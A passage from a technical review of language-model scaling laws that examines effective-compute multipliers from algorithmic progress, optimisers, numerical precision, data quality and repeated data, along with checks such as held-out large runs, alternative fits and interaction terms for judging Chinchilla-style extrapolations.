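and use these in the Chinchilla formula in place of N and D. (Other researchers use effective data in the same way to discount repeated tokens.) This amounts to letting A and B shrink exponentially over time while the exponents stay fixed. Because the two savings multiply, effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D and doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

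"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate comes from the paper's preferred version of its model. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The paper's best-known number extrapolates this rate from 2014 to 2023, which implies progress equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190 times, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million times. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

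Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution, assuming that it lowered both terms by the same percentage. They estimated a 4.6% cut, equivalent to 7.2 times the compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Under the Chinchilla refit, the same cut would be equivalent to only 1.3 times the compute. The estimates differ because Ho and colleagues set E to zero, since their data could not determine it. Their exponents, like Kaplan's, therefore describe the whole loss and are much smaller than the refit's. They report that including E did not change the doubling times in practice.

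Most of the measured efficiency gain was in data rather than parameters, but the method can't separate better text from better use of the same text. It also doesn't establish that the gains were fixed factors, because versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version. They explained 88 to 91% of the variation, compared with about 91% for the preferred version.

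### How much of the gain depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the gain is the same factor at every compute budget.

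They first undid modern improvements one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

| Improvement | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87× |
| Adam-type optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

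Multiplying these gains together, as the formula suggests, can overstate their combined effect. Four changes made since 2017 should together have been worth 3.55 times the compute, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. The team suggests that an old component performs worse inside a modern model than in its original one. Compared with an LSTM, the recurrent architecture common before transformers, the combined gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate estimates predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

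The team then trained both architectures at a range of sizes and fitted the loss above a shared floor of 1.9 nats as a power law in compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the four changes undone, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' exponents are close, so the four changes reduce the compute needed by a nearly fixed factor. But the modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

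Switching from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's doesn't change E, A, B, α or β, but it also saves more at larger scales, because Kaplan's recommended model size gets further from the optimum as the budget grows.

Extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the gains come to 3,360 times the compute:

| Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352× |
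| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's allocation | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only about 20-fold.

The evidence that the LSTM gap grows with scale is fairly good, since the team measured it directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the higher of two losses and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. The total of 3,360 is much less certain. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer used about 2×10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves stay anchored to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers.

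Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.7 for better allocation from DeepMind's rounded published coefficients, but the refit gives about 2.4 at the same budget. Both figures assume that labs had been following Kaplan's recommendation.

Their argument about reference points doesn't depend on these numbers. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same methods, appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. But the same models are always 2 times as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that measure there is no progress. The 63% rate comes entirely from growing compute, so an annual rate of algorithmic progress means little without a named baseline.

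Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argued that Ho's estimate could be about ten times too high because the models with better methods also tended to use more compute.

The distinction matters for forecasts of what better algorithms could do without more hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) plots a model's capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. A fixed-factor gain shifts the line, while a scale-dependent gain changes its slope. The paper's main estimate assumes only shifts, but an appendix considers changes in slope, under which the same algorithms would help more at large compute budgets than at small ones.

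*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the constant-multiplier model misspecified because past progress has mostly favoured large scales. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automating AI research would then suddenly improve algorithms, but developers could not use all of the improvement until they had more compute. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues supports a milder version, since they found some gains that were nearly the same at every scale they tested.

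### Optimisers

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with four newer ones. They trained more than 250 OLMo and LLaMA models, with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

Fitting all five coefficients separately for each optimiser gave misleading results. AdamW had α = 0.49, β = 0.38 and E = 2.11, while Muon had α = 0.40, β = 0.27 and E = 1.90. Taken literally, these values mean that Muon scales worse with both parameters and data but has a much lower loss floor, E. Models trained and tested on the same text should have the same E whichever optimiser is used, so errors in E were probably offset by errors in the exponents. A was also poorly determined, with an estimate of 4,966 and a standard error of 4,612 for AdamW.

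The team's solution was to fit the five numbers to AdamW alone and keep them for the other optimisers, with only two new numbers for each:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

Here ρ_N multiplies the parameters and ρ_D the data. Every ρ_N was between 0.95 and 1.02, so nearly all the benefit was in data:

| Optimiser | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, LLaMA models |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
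| Scion | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

For the OLMo models, Muon's two multipliers combine to 2.08 × 0.96, or about twice the compute. For the LLaMA models, they combine to 1.44 times. The two families were also trained on different text, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a multiplier measured in one setup evidently doesn't apply to another.

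These savings are measured in tokens. SOAP's updates take longer than AdamW's, so its multiplier on the OLMo models fell from 2.57 to 1.44 when the team replaced D with run time. The run-time multiplier also depends on the hardware and software.

It is less clear whether the gains are fixed factors. When the team fitted only models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, sharing the exponents more than halved the error. But on the OLMo runs, the shared formula's fitting error for Muon was about 27 times that of Muon's separate fit. A formula with two free numbers should fit less closely than one with five, but a gap that large suggests that fixed multipliers don't fully describe the gains. Volkova and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the data savings shrank as models grew. In their own simplified mathematical model, a faster optimiser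 changes the exponent. To reconcile this with a fixed multiplier, they have to assume that theoretical loss converts to real loss differently for each optimiser.

If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are fixed, any such drift should disappear in large, well-trained models.

### Numerical precision

Training with fewer bits per number is cheaper but less accurate. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe the lost accuracy as a loss of effective parameters. They trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits and fitted

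N_eff = N × f(P), with f(P) ≈ (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where P is the number of bits and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the stored attention values, and the three effects roughly multiply.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for each operation is proportional to the precision P, so a fixed budget covers 16/P times as many operations as it would at 16 bits. By the proof above, effective compute is then C × (16/P) × f(P). Because C is a separate factor, the best precision is the same for every budget. Kumar and colleagues reached this conclusion through a longer derivation and put the best value at 7 to 8 bits. Their fitted constants give f(7) ≈ 0.74, so training at 7 bits would be equivalent to training at 16 bits with about 1.7 times the compute. In practice the gain is smaller, because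 halving the bits doesn't quite halve the compute needed for each operation.

By contrast, rounding the weights after training raises the loss by an amount that grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with model size, so the researchers add it as a separate term. No fixed multiplier could produce this effect, because when a small model has already trained on a lot of text, training it on even more can make the rounded version worse.

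Even for rounding during training, later work disputes the fixed factor. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the effective-parameter law deviated significantly from real results at low precision. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fits the added loss δ directly and then converts it into a parameter multiplier:

multiplier = (A/(A + δ·N^α))^(1/α)

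The multiplier turned out to vary with model size, the amount of training data and the coarseness of the rounding. Under the Chinchilla refit, a penalty of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 8% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter model, but 28% in a 70-billion-parameter model. The multiplier stays the same across model sizes only if, as the model grows, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as A/N^α.

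*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov et al., 2025) applies multipliers to both N and D to judge a 4-bit training method. Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective parameter count to 0.64 of the actual count, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective data to 0.94 of the actual amount. The product is 0.60, so 4-bit training is worthwhile only if it runs at least 1.66 times as fast as the 8-bit baseline. The measured speed-up was at most about 1.8 times, a net gain of 8% in the best case. Even that gain is uncertain, because the multipliers come from models with 30 million parameters, while the largest speed-ups occur at much larger sizes. The case for 4 bits is stronger at inference, because the forward pass alone ran up to 2.4 times as fast.

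### Data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a measure of text quality, Q, to the data term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

They corrupted 0% to 50% of the training samples by replacing half the tokens in each corrupted sample with random ones. Q is the share of samples left intact, and γ is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the γ for precision. They trained language models of one size on 100 million to 10 billion tokens and found β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

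The data term equals B/(Q^(γ/β)·D)^β, so the multiplier on D is Q^(γ/β). Effective data therefore falls more slowly than quality only if γ/β < 1, whereas the paper draws that conclusion from γ < 1. The ratio is 1.01, so with a quarter of the samples corrupted, the model learns about as much as it would from the intact three quarters alone. In the paper's translation experiments the ratio was 0.69, so the corrupted samples there retained some value.

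Randomly swapped tokens are a poor stand-in for the differences between real web pages. A stricter filter changes what the text is about as well as how clean it is, which can change E and the exponents. To compare two filters, a team should train a model on the output of each and measure both models' loss on the same held-out text.

### Testing for a fixed factor

To test whether a gain is a fixed factor, a team has to train both methods at several scales and tune each at every scale, because uneven tuning distorts the exponents.

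The simplest way to check whether a method saves a fixed factor of compute, without using a formula, is to divide the compute one method needs to reach a target loss by the compute the other needs, and repeat this for several targets. If the factor is fixed, the ratio is the same at every target. In the LSTM experiment, the ratio rose from 7.9 to 29. If both methods have the same E, a fixed factor also gives parallel lines on a plot of log(L − E) against log C, and the horizontal distance between them is the logarithm of the saving.

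To estimate savings in parameters and data separately, the team can fit the Chinchilla formula to both methods' results in two ways. In the first fit, the methods share E, α and β, but each has its own A and B. In the second, they share only E. If the second fit predicts held-out larger models no better than the first, a fixed factor adequately describes the savings over that range. Fitting all five coefficients separately for each method and comparing the exponents is much less reliable, as the results for AdamW and Muon show.

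Even a careful test can miss a saving that changes slowly with model size. The refit's α has a standard error of 0.02. If the α values of two methods differed by that much, the parameter multiplier would change by a factor of 1.5 over a thousandfold range of model sizes. A saving of 1.35 times at 100 million parameters could grow to 2 times at 100 billion, or become a slight loss.

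## Checking a fit before extrapolating from it

Labs mostly use scaling formulas far outside the range of the runs they were fitted to. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run in the isoFLOP study that preceded it. A formula can fit small runs closely and still be badly wrong at much larger scales. Several checks can expose a weak fit before it is used to extrapolate, and most need no new training runs.

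### Hold out the largest runs

The most direct check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit, predict their losses and compare the predictions with the measurements. Holding out runs at random is a much weaker test, because most of the held-out runs lie between runs used in the fit.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tried this on the DeepMind runs. When they fitted Chinchilla's formula to all the isoFLOP runs, it matched even the largest ones well. When they fitted it to only the low-compute runs, with a 50-fold gap in compute between the largest fitted run and the largest held-out one, its predictions for the held-out runs were clearly worse, and they got worse still as the gap widened.

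The DeepMind runs span too little compute for a longer test, so Li and Maddison trained their own models, with up to 2 billion parameters and between 9×10^14 and 6×10^19 FLOP. They also trained a smaller set with a different architecture and different text. On both sets they compared Chinchilla's formula with their own alternative, the noisy quadratic system. They report average Huber penalties, which correspond to roughly these average errors in the predicted loss:

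| Models | Compute gap | Chinchilla, fitted runs | Chinchilla, held-out runs | Alternative, fitted runs | Alternative, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style | 1,024× | 0.8% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Pythia-style | 64× | 1.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama-style | 6× | 0.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

In every row, Chinchilla's formula matched the fitted runs more closely than the alternative but predicted the held-out runs less accurately. A small error on the fitted runs therefore doesn't justify trusting a long extrapolation. When Li and Maddison varied the gap between the fitted and held-out runs, the two methods predicted about equally well up to a gap of about 20-fold, but Chinchilla's formula was much less accurate by 100-fold.

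The noisy quadratic system treats training as a descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, ordered from steepest to shallowest. A model with N parameters can move only in the N steepest. After K training steps, the predicted loss is

L = E + Σ_{n>N} P/n^p + Σ_{n≤N} (P/n^p)·(1 − Q/n^q)^(2K) + noise

where P, p, Q and q are fitted numbers. The first sum is the error in the directions that the model is too small to use. It is roughly proportional to 1/N^(p−1), so it corresponds to Chinchilla's model-size term. The second sum is the error that training has not yet removed. Each step shrinks the error in direction n by the same factor, which is close to 1 for the shallow directions, so the model learns those slowly. This sum corresponds to the data term.

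The alternative formula includes a noise term, which Chinchilla's formula lacks. A small batch of text gives only a rough estimate of which way to adjust the model's weights, so the noise shrinks as the batch grows. The alternative can therefore predict the effect of batch size, though not precisely. On held-out runs with varied batch sizes, its average error was about 6%, compared with 10% for Chinchilla's formula.

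These results come from very small models. The largest run used about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute and a context of 128 tokens. Li and Maddison also report one initial learning rate for the whole series, which can distort the model-size exponent. The alternative's E is no easier to interpret, since on the same text and model family it was 0.45 nats for runs with the Adam optimiser and a decaying learning rate, and 1.12 nats for runs with plain gradient descent at a constant rate. The limit of about 20-fold is a useful warning, but a team should measure its own limit.

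### Look for other fits that are nearly as good

A hold-out test rarely reaches the scale of the planned run. Beyond the largest completed run, the only evidence is the shape of the fitted curve, so it matters how many different curves fit the data about equally well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested this on four sets of runs: DeepMind's, Meta's for Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from an open project called Delphi. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to each set with DeepMind's procedure, using 3,125 starting points. Then they searched for other values of the five coefficients whose error was no higher than the best fit's, and looked for the highest and lowest predicted losses among them at 300 times the compute of the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter.

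The two extreme fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. By the usual criterion, both fits were at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned.

These factors are so large partly because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. On the refit's curve, increasing compute 14-fold from 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, and increasing it 146-fold lowers the loss by about 0.08. A forecast can therefore be close in nats and still be useless for deciding how much compute to buy.

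Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so many other fits could match them. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

To establish how low the error could go, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a search that rules out whole regions of values at once. They first rewrote the formula as

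L = E + C_N·r_N^ln(N/N_min) + C_D·r_D^ln(D/D_min)

Here N_min and D_min are the smallest values in the dataset, C_N and C_D are the sizes of the two terms at those values, and r_N and r_D are e^(−α) and e^(−β). In this form, raising any of the five numbers can never lower the predicted loss of any run. The search then works like this:

1. Take a box, meaning a range for each of the five numbers. The predictions from its lowest and highest corners bracket the prediction of every fit inside it.
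2. Compare each measured loss with its bracket. If the bracket runs from 2.40 to 2.50 nats and the measured loss is 2.60, every fit in the box is at least 0.10 nats too low for that run.
3. Average the penalties for these unavoidable errors. No fit in the box can have a lower error than this.
4. Discard the box if that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split it in half along its widest side and repeat.
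5. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A similar search finds the range of predictions at a larger scale. It discards boxes that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit and examines those with the most extreme predictions first. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran it on ten artificial data points with 2% noise, using a simpler formula with one power law in compute. Two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute at 300 times the fitted range. A better optimiser could not remove that gap. But the researchers generated the points from two joined power laws so that several curves would fit well, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

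For the five-number formula, getting the same guarantee at a tight tolerance needed more computing power than was available. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme fits. A better-optimised starting fit would narrow the range, so the figures show a risk of the standard procedure rather than measure what the data allow.

A bootstrap shows how much the forecast changes when the runs are resampled. Searching for other coefficient values that fit the same runs about equally well shows how much the forecast can vary even without resampling. Neither method includes the variation from repeating a training run with a different random seed.

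### Test whether parameters and data act independently

Chinchilla's formula adds a term in N to a term in D, so the predicted benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of text, and the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. The same is true of any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D, so if the benefit does depend on the amount of text, changing the exponents can't fix the problem.

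Videau and colleagues estimated this derivative from the Farseer runs by fitting a small curved surface to the runs around each point. It was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that parameters and data reinforce each other. Growing both lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate gains. Their formula, Skaling, allows for this with one extra exponent:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

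Suppose k is 0.5 and both terms inside the brackets equal 1. The reducible loss is then √2, or 1.414. Halving either term lowers it by 0.189, but halving both lowers it by 0.414, more than twice as much. With k = 1, halving both would lower it exactly twice as much as halving one.

The noisy quadratic system also predicts a negative mixed derivative, apart from its noise term. An extra parameter gives the model one more direction to learn, and the benefit depends on how many steps the model has to learn that direction. Neither team tested the other's formula, so it isn't clear whether they found the same flaw in the Chinchilla formula.

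Videau and colleagues show that adding a product of N and D terms to Chinchilla's sum fails. The product needs a negative coefficient to match the measured interaction, and the formula would then predict that adding parameters raises the loss for large models trained on little text.

They tested Skaling on two grids. The Farseer grid has models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. Their own SK-Grid has 134 runs, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The table gives the average error on held-out runs:

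| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, Chinchilla | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Far extrapolation | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The advantage is consistent in the first three rows. In the last row, which is the most relevant for planning a large model, the error fell by a factor of seven on SK-Grid, but on Farseer the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Both results rest on few runs, three for SK-Grid and seven for Farseer.

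Videau and colleagues also fitted both formulas to only the low-compute edges of each grid, which are small models trained at many token counts and short runs at many model sizes. On SK-Grid, Chinchilla's far-extrapolation error rose to 14.63%, while Skaling's was 1.15%. But in both of those fits, A ended at the upper limit the team set for the search, so the search limits may have affected the errors.

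A planner who has chosen a ratio of tokens to parameters may not need a formula for both N and D. In another test, the team held out the eight largest runs at each of 14 fixed ratios on the Farseer grid. Power laws in compute, fitted separately at each ratio, had an average error of 0.99%, compared with 0.60% for Skaling and 2.34% for Chinchilla's formula. At ratios of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the separate power laws were the most accurate.

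Skaling does not solve the problem of estimating E. On the Farseer grid, switching from Chinchilla's formula to Skaling lowered the fitted E from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean that the irreducible loss is near zero. With k below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scales, and none of their runs were large enough to distinguish a slow fall from a constant.

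How strongly N and D interact also varies between datasets. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on these two grids but 0.77 on the DeepMind runs, where the two formulas were about equally accurate. Tuning may explain some of the difference. The SK-Grid runs used learning rates and batch sizes tuned for each combination of N and D, and Videau and colleagues warn that poor tuning can hide an interaction. A team can test its own runs by fitting the formula with k fixed at 1 and again with k free, then comparing the errors on held-out large runs.

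### Compare the formula with a flexible regression

A more general check is to fit the same runs with a method that assumes almost nothing about the shape of the curve. If that method predicts held-out runs much better than the formula does, the formula is missing some pattern in the data.

Using 240 of the DeepMind runs, Barkeshli and colleagues compared Chinchilla's formula with a small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts each loss from the losses of similar runs. They fitted each method to 80% of the runs, used it to predict the losses of the other 20%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The neural network and the kernel regression had a mean squared error nearly 50% lower than the formula's, so their typical error was a little under 30% smaller.

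They suggest replacing the formula with such regressions, but their test supports this only within the range of the data. The splits were random, so nearly every held-out run was similar to some of the fitted ones. Nothing built into a neural network makes it follow a power law or level off at a floor beyond its data, and the DeepMind test did not measure how well it extrapolates.

The regression is more useful for checking how the formula divides compute between model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues used the neural network to predict the loss on a fine grid of N and D, found the lowest point for each compute budget, and fitted power laws to those points. The best model size grew as C^0.482, compared with C^0.513 for Chinchilla's formula on the same runs. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the model grows by a factor of 28 with the first exponent and 35 with the second, which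 is close agreement for two methods with such different assumptions.

### Count the passes through the data

All the fits so far assume that every training token is new. Suppose a lab has 10 billion tokens of suitable text and trains on them 40 times. Entering D = 400 billion in the formula would make the forecast too optimistic, because a model learns less from text it has already seen.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes (epochs) through the data. They measured the loss on held-out text, since a model can lower its training loss on repeated text by memorising it. They kept Chinchilla's formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data:

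D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With R = 0, D′ equals D. With R* = 15, the formula gives:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
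| 100 | 16.0 | 15% |

However many passes the model makes over the text, it can never do better than it would with 16 times as much new text. In the example of 40 passes, the 400 billion tokens help only as much as 149 billion new ones would. The refit's data term is then 0.171 nats instead of 0.119, so the plain formula would predict a loss 0.052 nats too low.

Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

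Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text:

N′ = U_N + U_N·R_N*·(1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

Here U_N is that compute-optimal number, or N if the model is smaller, and R_N is N/U_N − 1. The fitted R_N* was smaller than R*, so excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. A lab short of text should therefore spend more of any extra compute on further passes than on a larger model. The team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3×10^21 FLOP, and a model 27% smaller than the one Chinchilla's formula gives reached a lower loss.

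The effective-data formula does not account for overfitting. D′ never falls as R grows, so the predicted loss can never rise with more passes. Some of Muennighoff's runs, including one with 44 passes, got worse midway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. The team expected suitable regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting, to prevent this.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) proposes a separate penalty for overfitting. It fits the Chinchilla formula to single-pass runs, then uses that fit to predict the loss of runs with repeated text as if every token were new. The gap between measured and predicted loss grew as a power of the number of repetitions, and more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique text. In the new formula, repeated tokens still lower the data term, but the penalty grows with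 each pass. Formulas based on effective data predicted too low a loss when there were many passes, and their error grew with every repetition.

A single value of R* may not suit every dataset either. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses repetition mathematically in linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, and finds that larger datasets can be repeated more times before repetition stops helping. The number of useful passes grows as the logarithm of the dataset's size in the basic case, and as a power of its size when the data follow Zipf's law. If language models behave similarly, a value of R* fitted on small datasets would underestimate the benefit of repeating large ones.

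*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in 21,345 training runs. The loss fell and then rose with more passes over the data. The number of passes at the turning point was proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the amount of unique text and N is the model size, so doubling U allowed about 31% more passes and doubling N allowed about 32% fewer. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. They can be trained on repeated text for far more passes than ordinary language models, with a predicted limit of about 1,100 passes for a 10-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary models.

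A forecaster can treat repeated tokens as new without much error for up to about four passes over the data. Beyond that, the fit should include runs with as many passes as the planned model and a similar ratio of parameters to unique tokens.

### Where the formula holds up

Chinchilla's formula is accurate enough for practical purposes within the range of the runs it was fitted to. Its average error in that range was 0.63% on the DeepMind runs, slightly lower than on the two grids that Videau and colleagues used. A more complicated formula is not necessarily more accurate. The Farseer team's nine-number formula had about twice the error of Chinchilla's inside both grids, though Videau and colleagues had difficulty fitting it and could not rule out that a better fit exists.

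The formula's advice on dividing a budget also tends to be more reliable than its loss forecasts. One reason is that raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, as Skaling does, changes the predicted losses but not their order, so for given values of A, B, α and β, the best N and D are the same as in Chinchilla's formula. An error that only stretches or compresses the reducible loss therefore doesn't change the allocation.

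The other reason is that the loss changes slowly near the optimum. At 10^24 FLOP, the refit predicts that a ratio of tokens to parameters ten times too high or too low raises the loss by only about 0.012 nats, or 0.6%. But a lab with the right ratio could reach that same loss with 37% less compute.

Even the recommended allocation can be wrong when extrapolated far, because k changes the fitted values of the other numbers. Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters on the Farseer grid directly from the slopes of the loss, without a formula. The ratio fell with compute, as Skaling predicted, whereas Chinchilla's formula predicted a slight rise. At 2×10^25 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid, Chinchilla's formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the other methods recommend 20 to 40. On SK-Grid, however, Skaling's best ratio rises with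 compute.

### What to report instead of a single curve

A forecast should come with a range and with enough detail for others to judge it:

- The range of predictions from all fits within a stated tolerance of the lowest error, along with the bootstrap interval. Both should be in nats and in the compute needed to reach a target loss.
- The error on held-out large runs and the compute gap in that test. An error of 2% at a 50-fold gap is weak support for a 1,000-fold extrapolation.
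- The prediction of at least one rival formula fitted to the same runs, such as Skaling with k free. If the two disagree, the forecast depends on an assumption that the data have not settled.
- The conditions under which the forecast applies, including the text, tokenizer, ratio of tokens to parameters, number of passes and batch size.

Predictions from the DeepMind runs depend on which runs are included in the fit. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, about 10^26 FLOP, the refit predicts a loss of 1.88 nats. The version of the refit that keeps the five excluded runs predicts about 1.94. Its E is 1.89, so under that version no amount of compute could reach 1.88. A forecast for this model from these runs should therefore give a range at least as wide as 1.88 to 1.94 nats, and state that the model would use more than 7,000 times the compute of the largest run in the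 fit.
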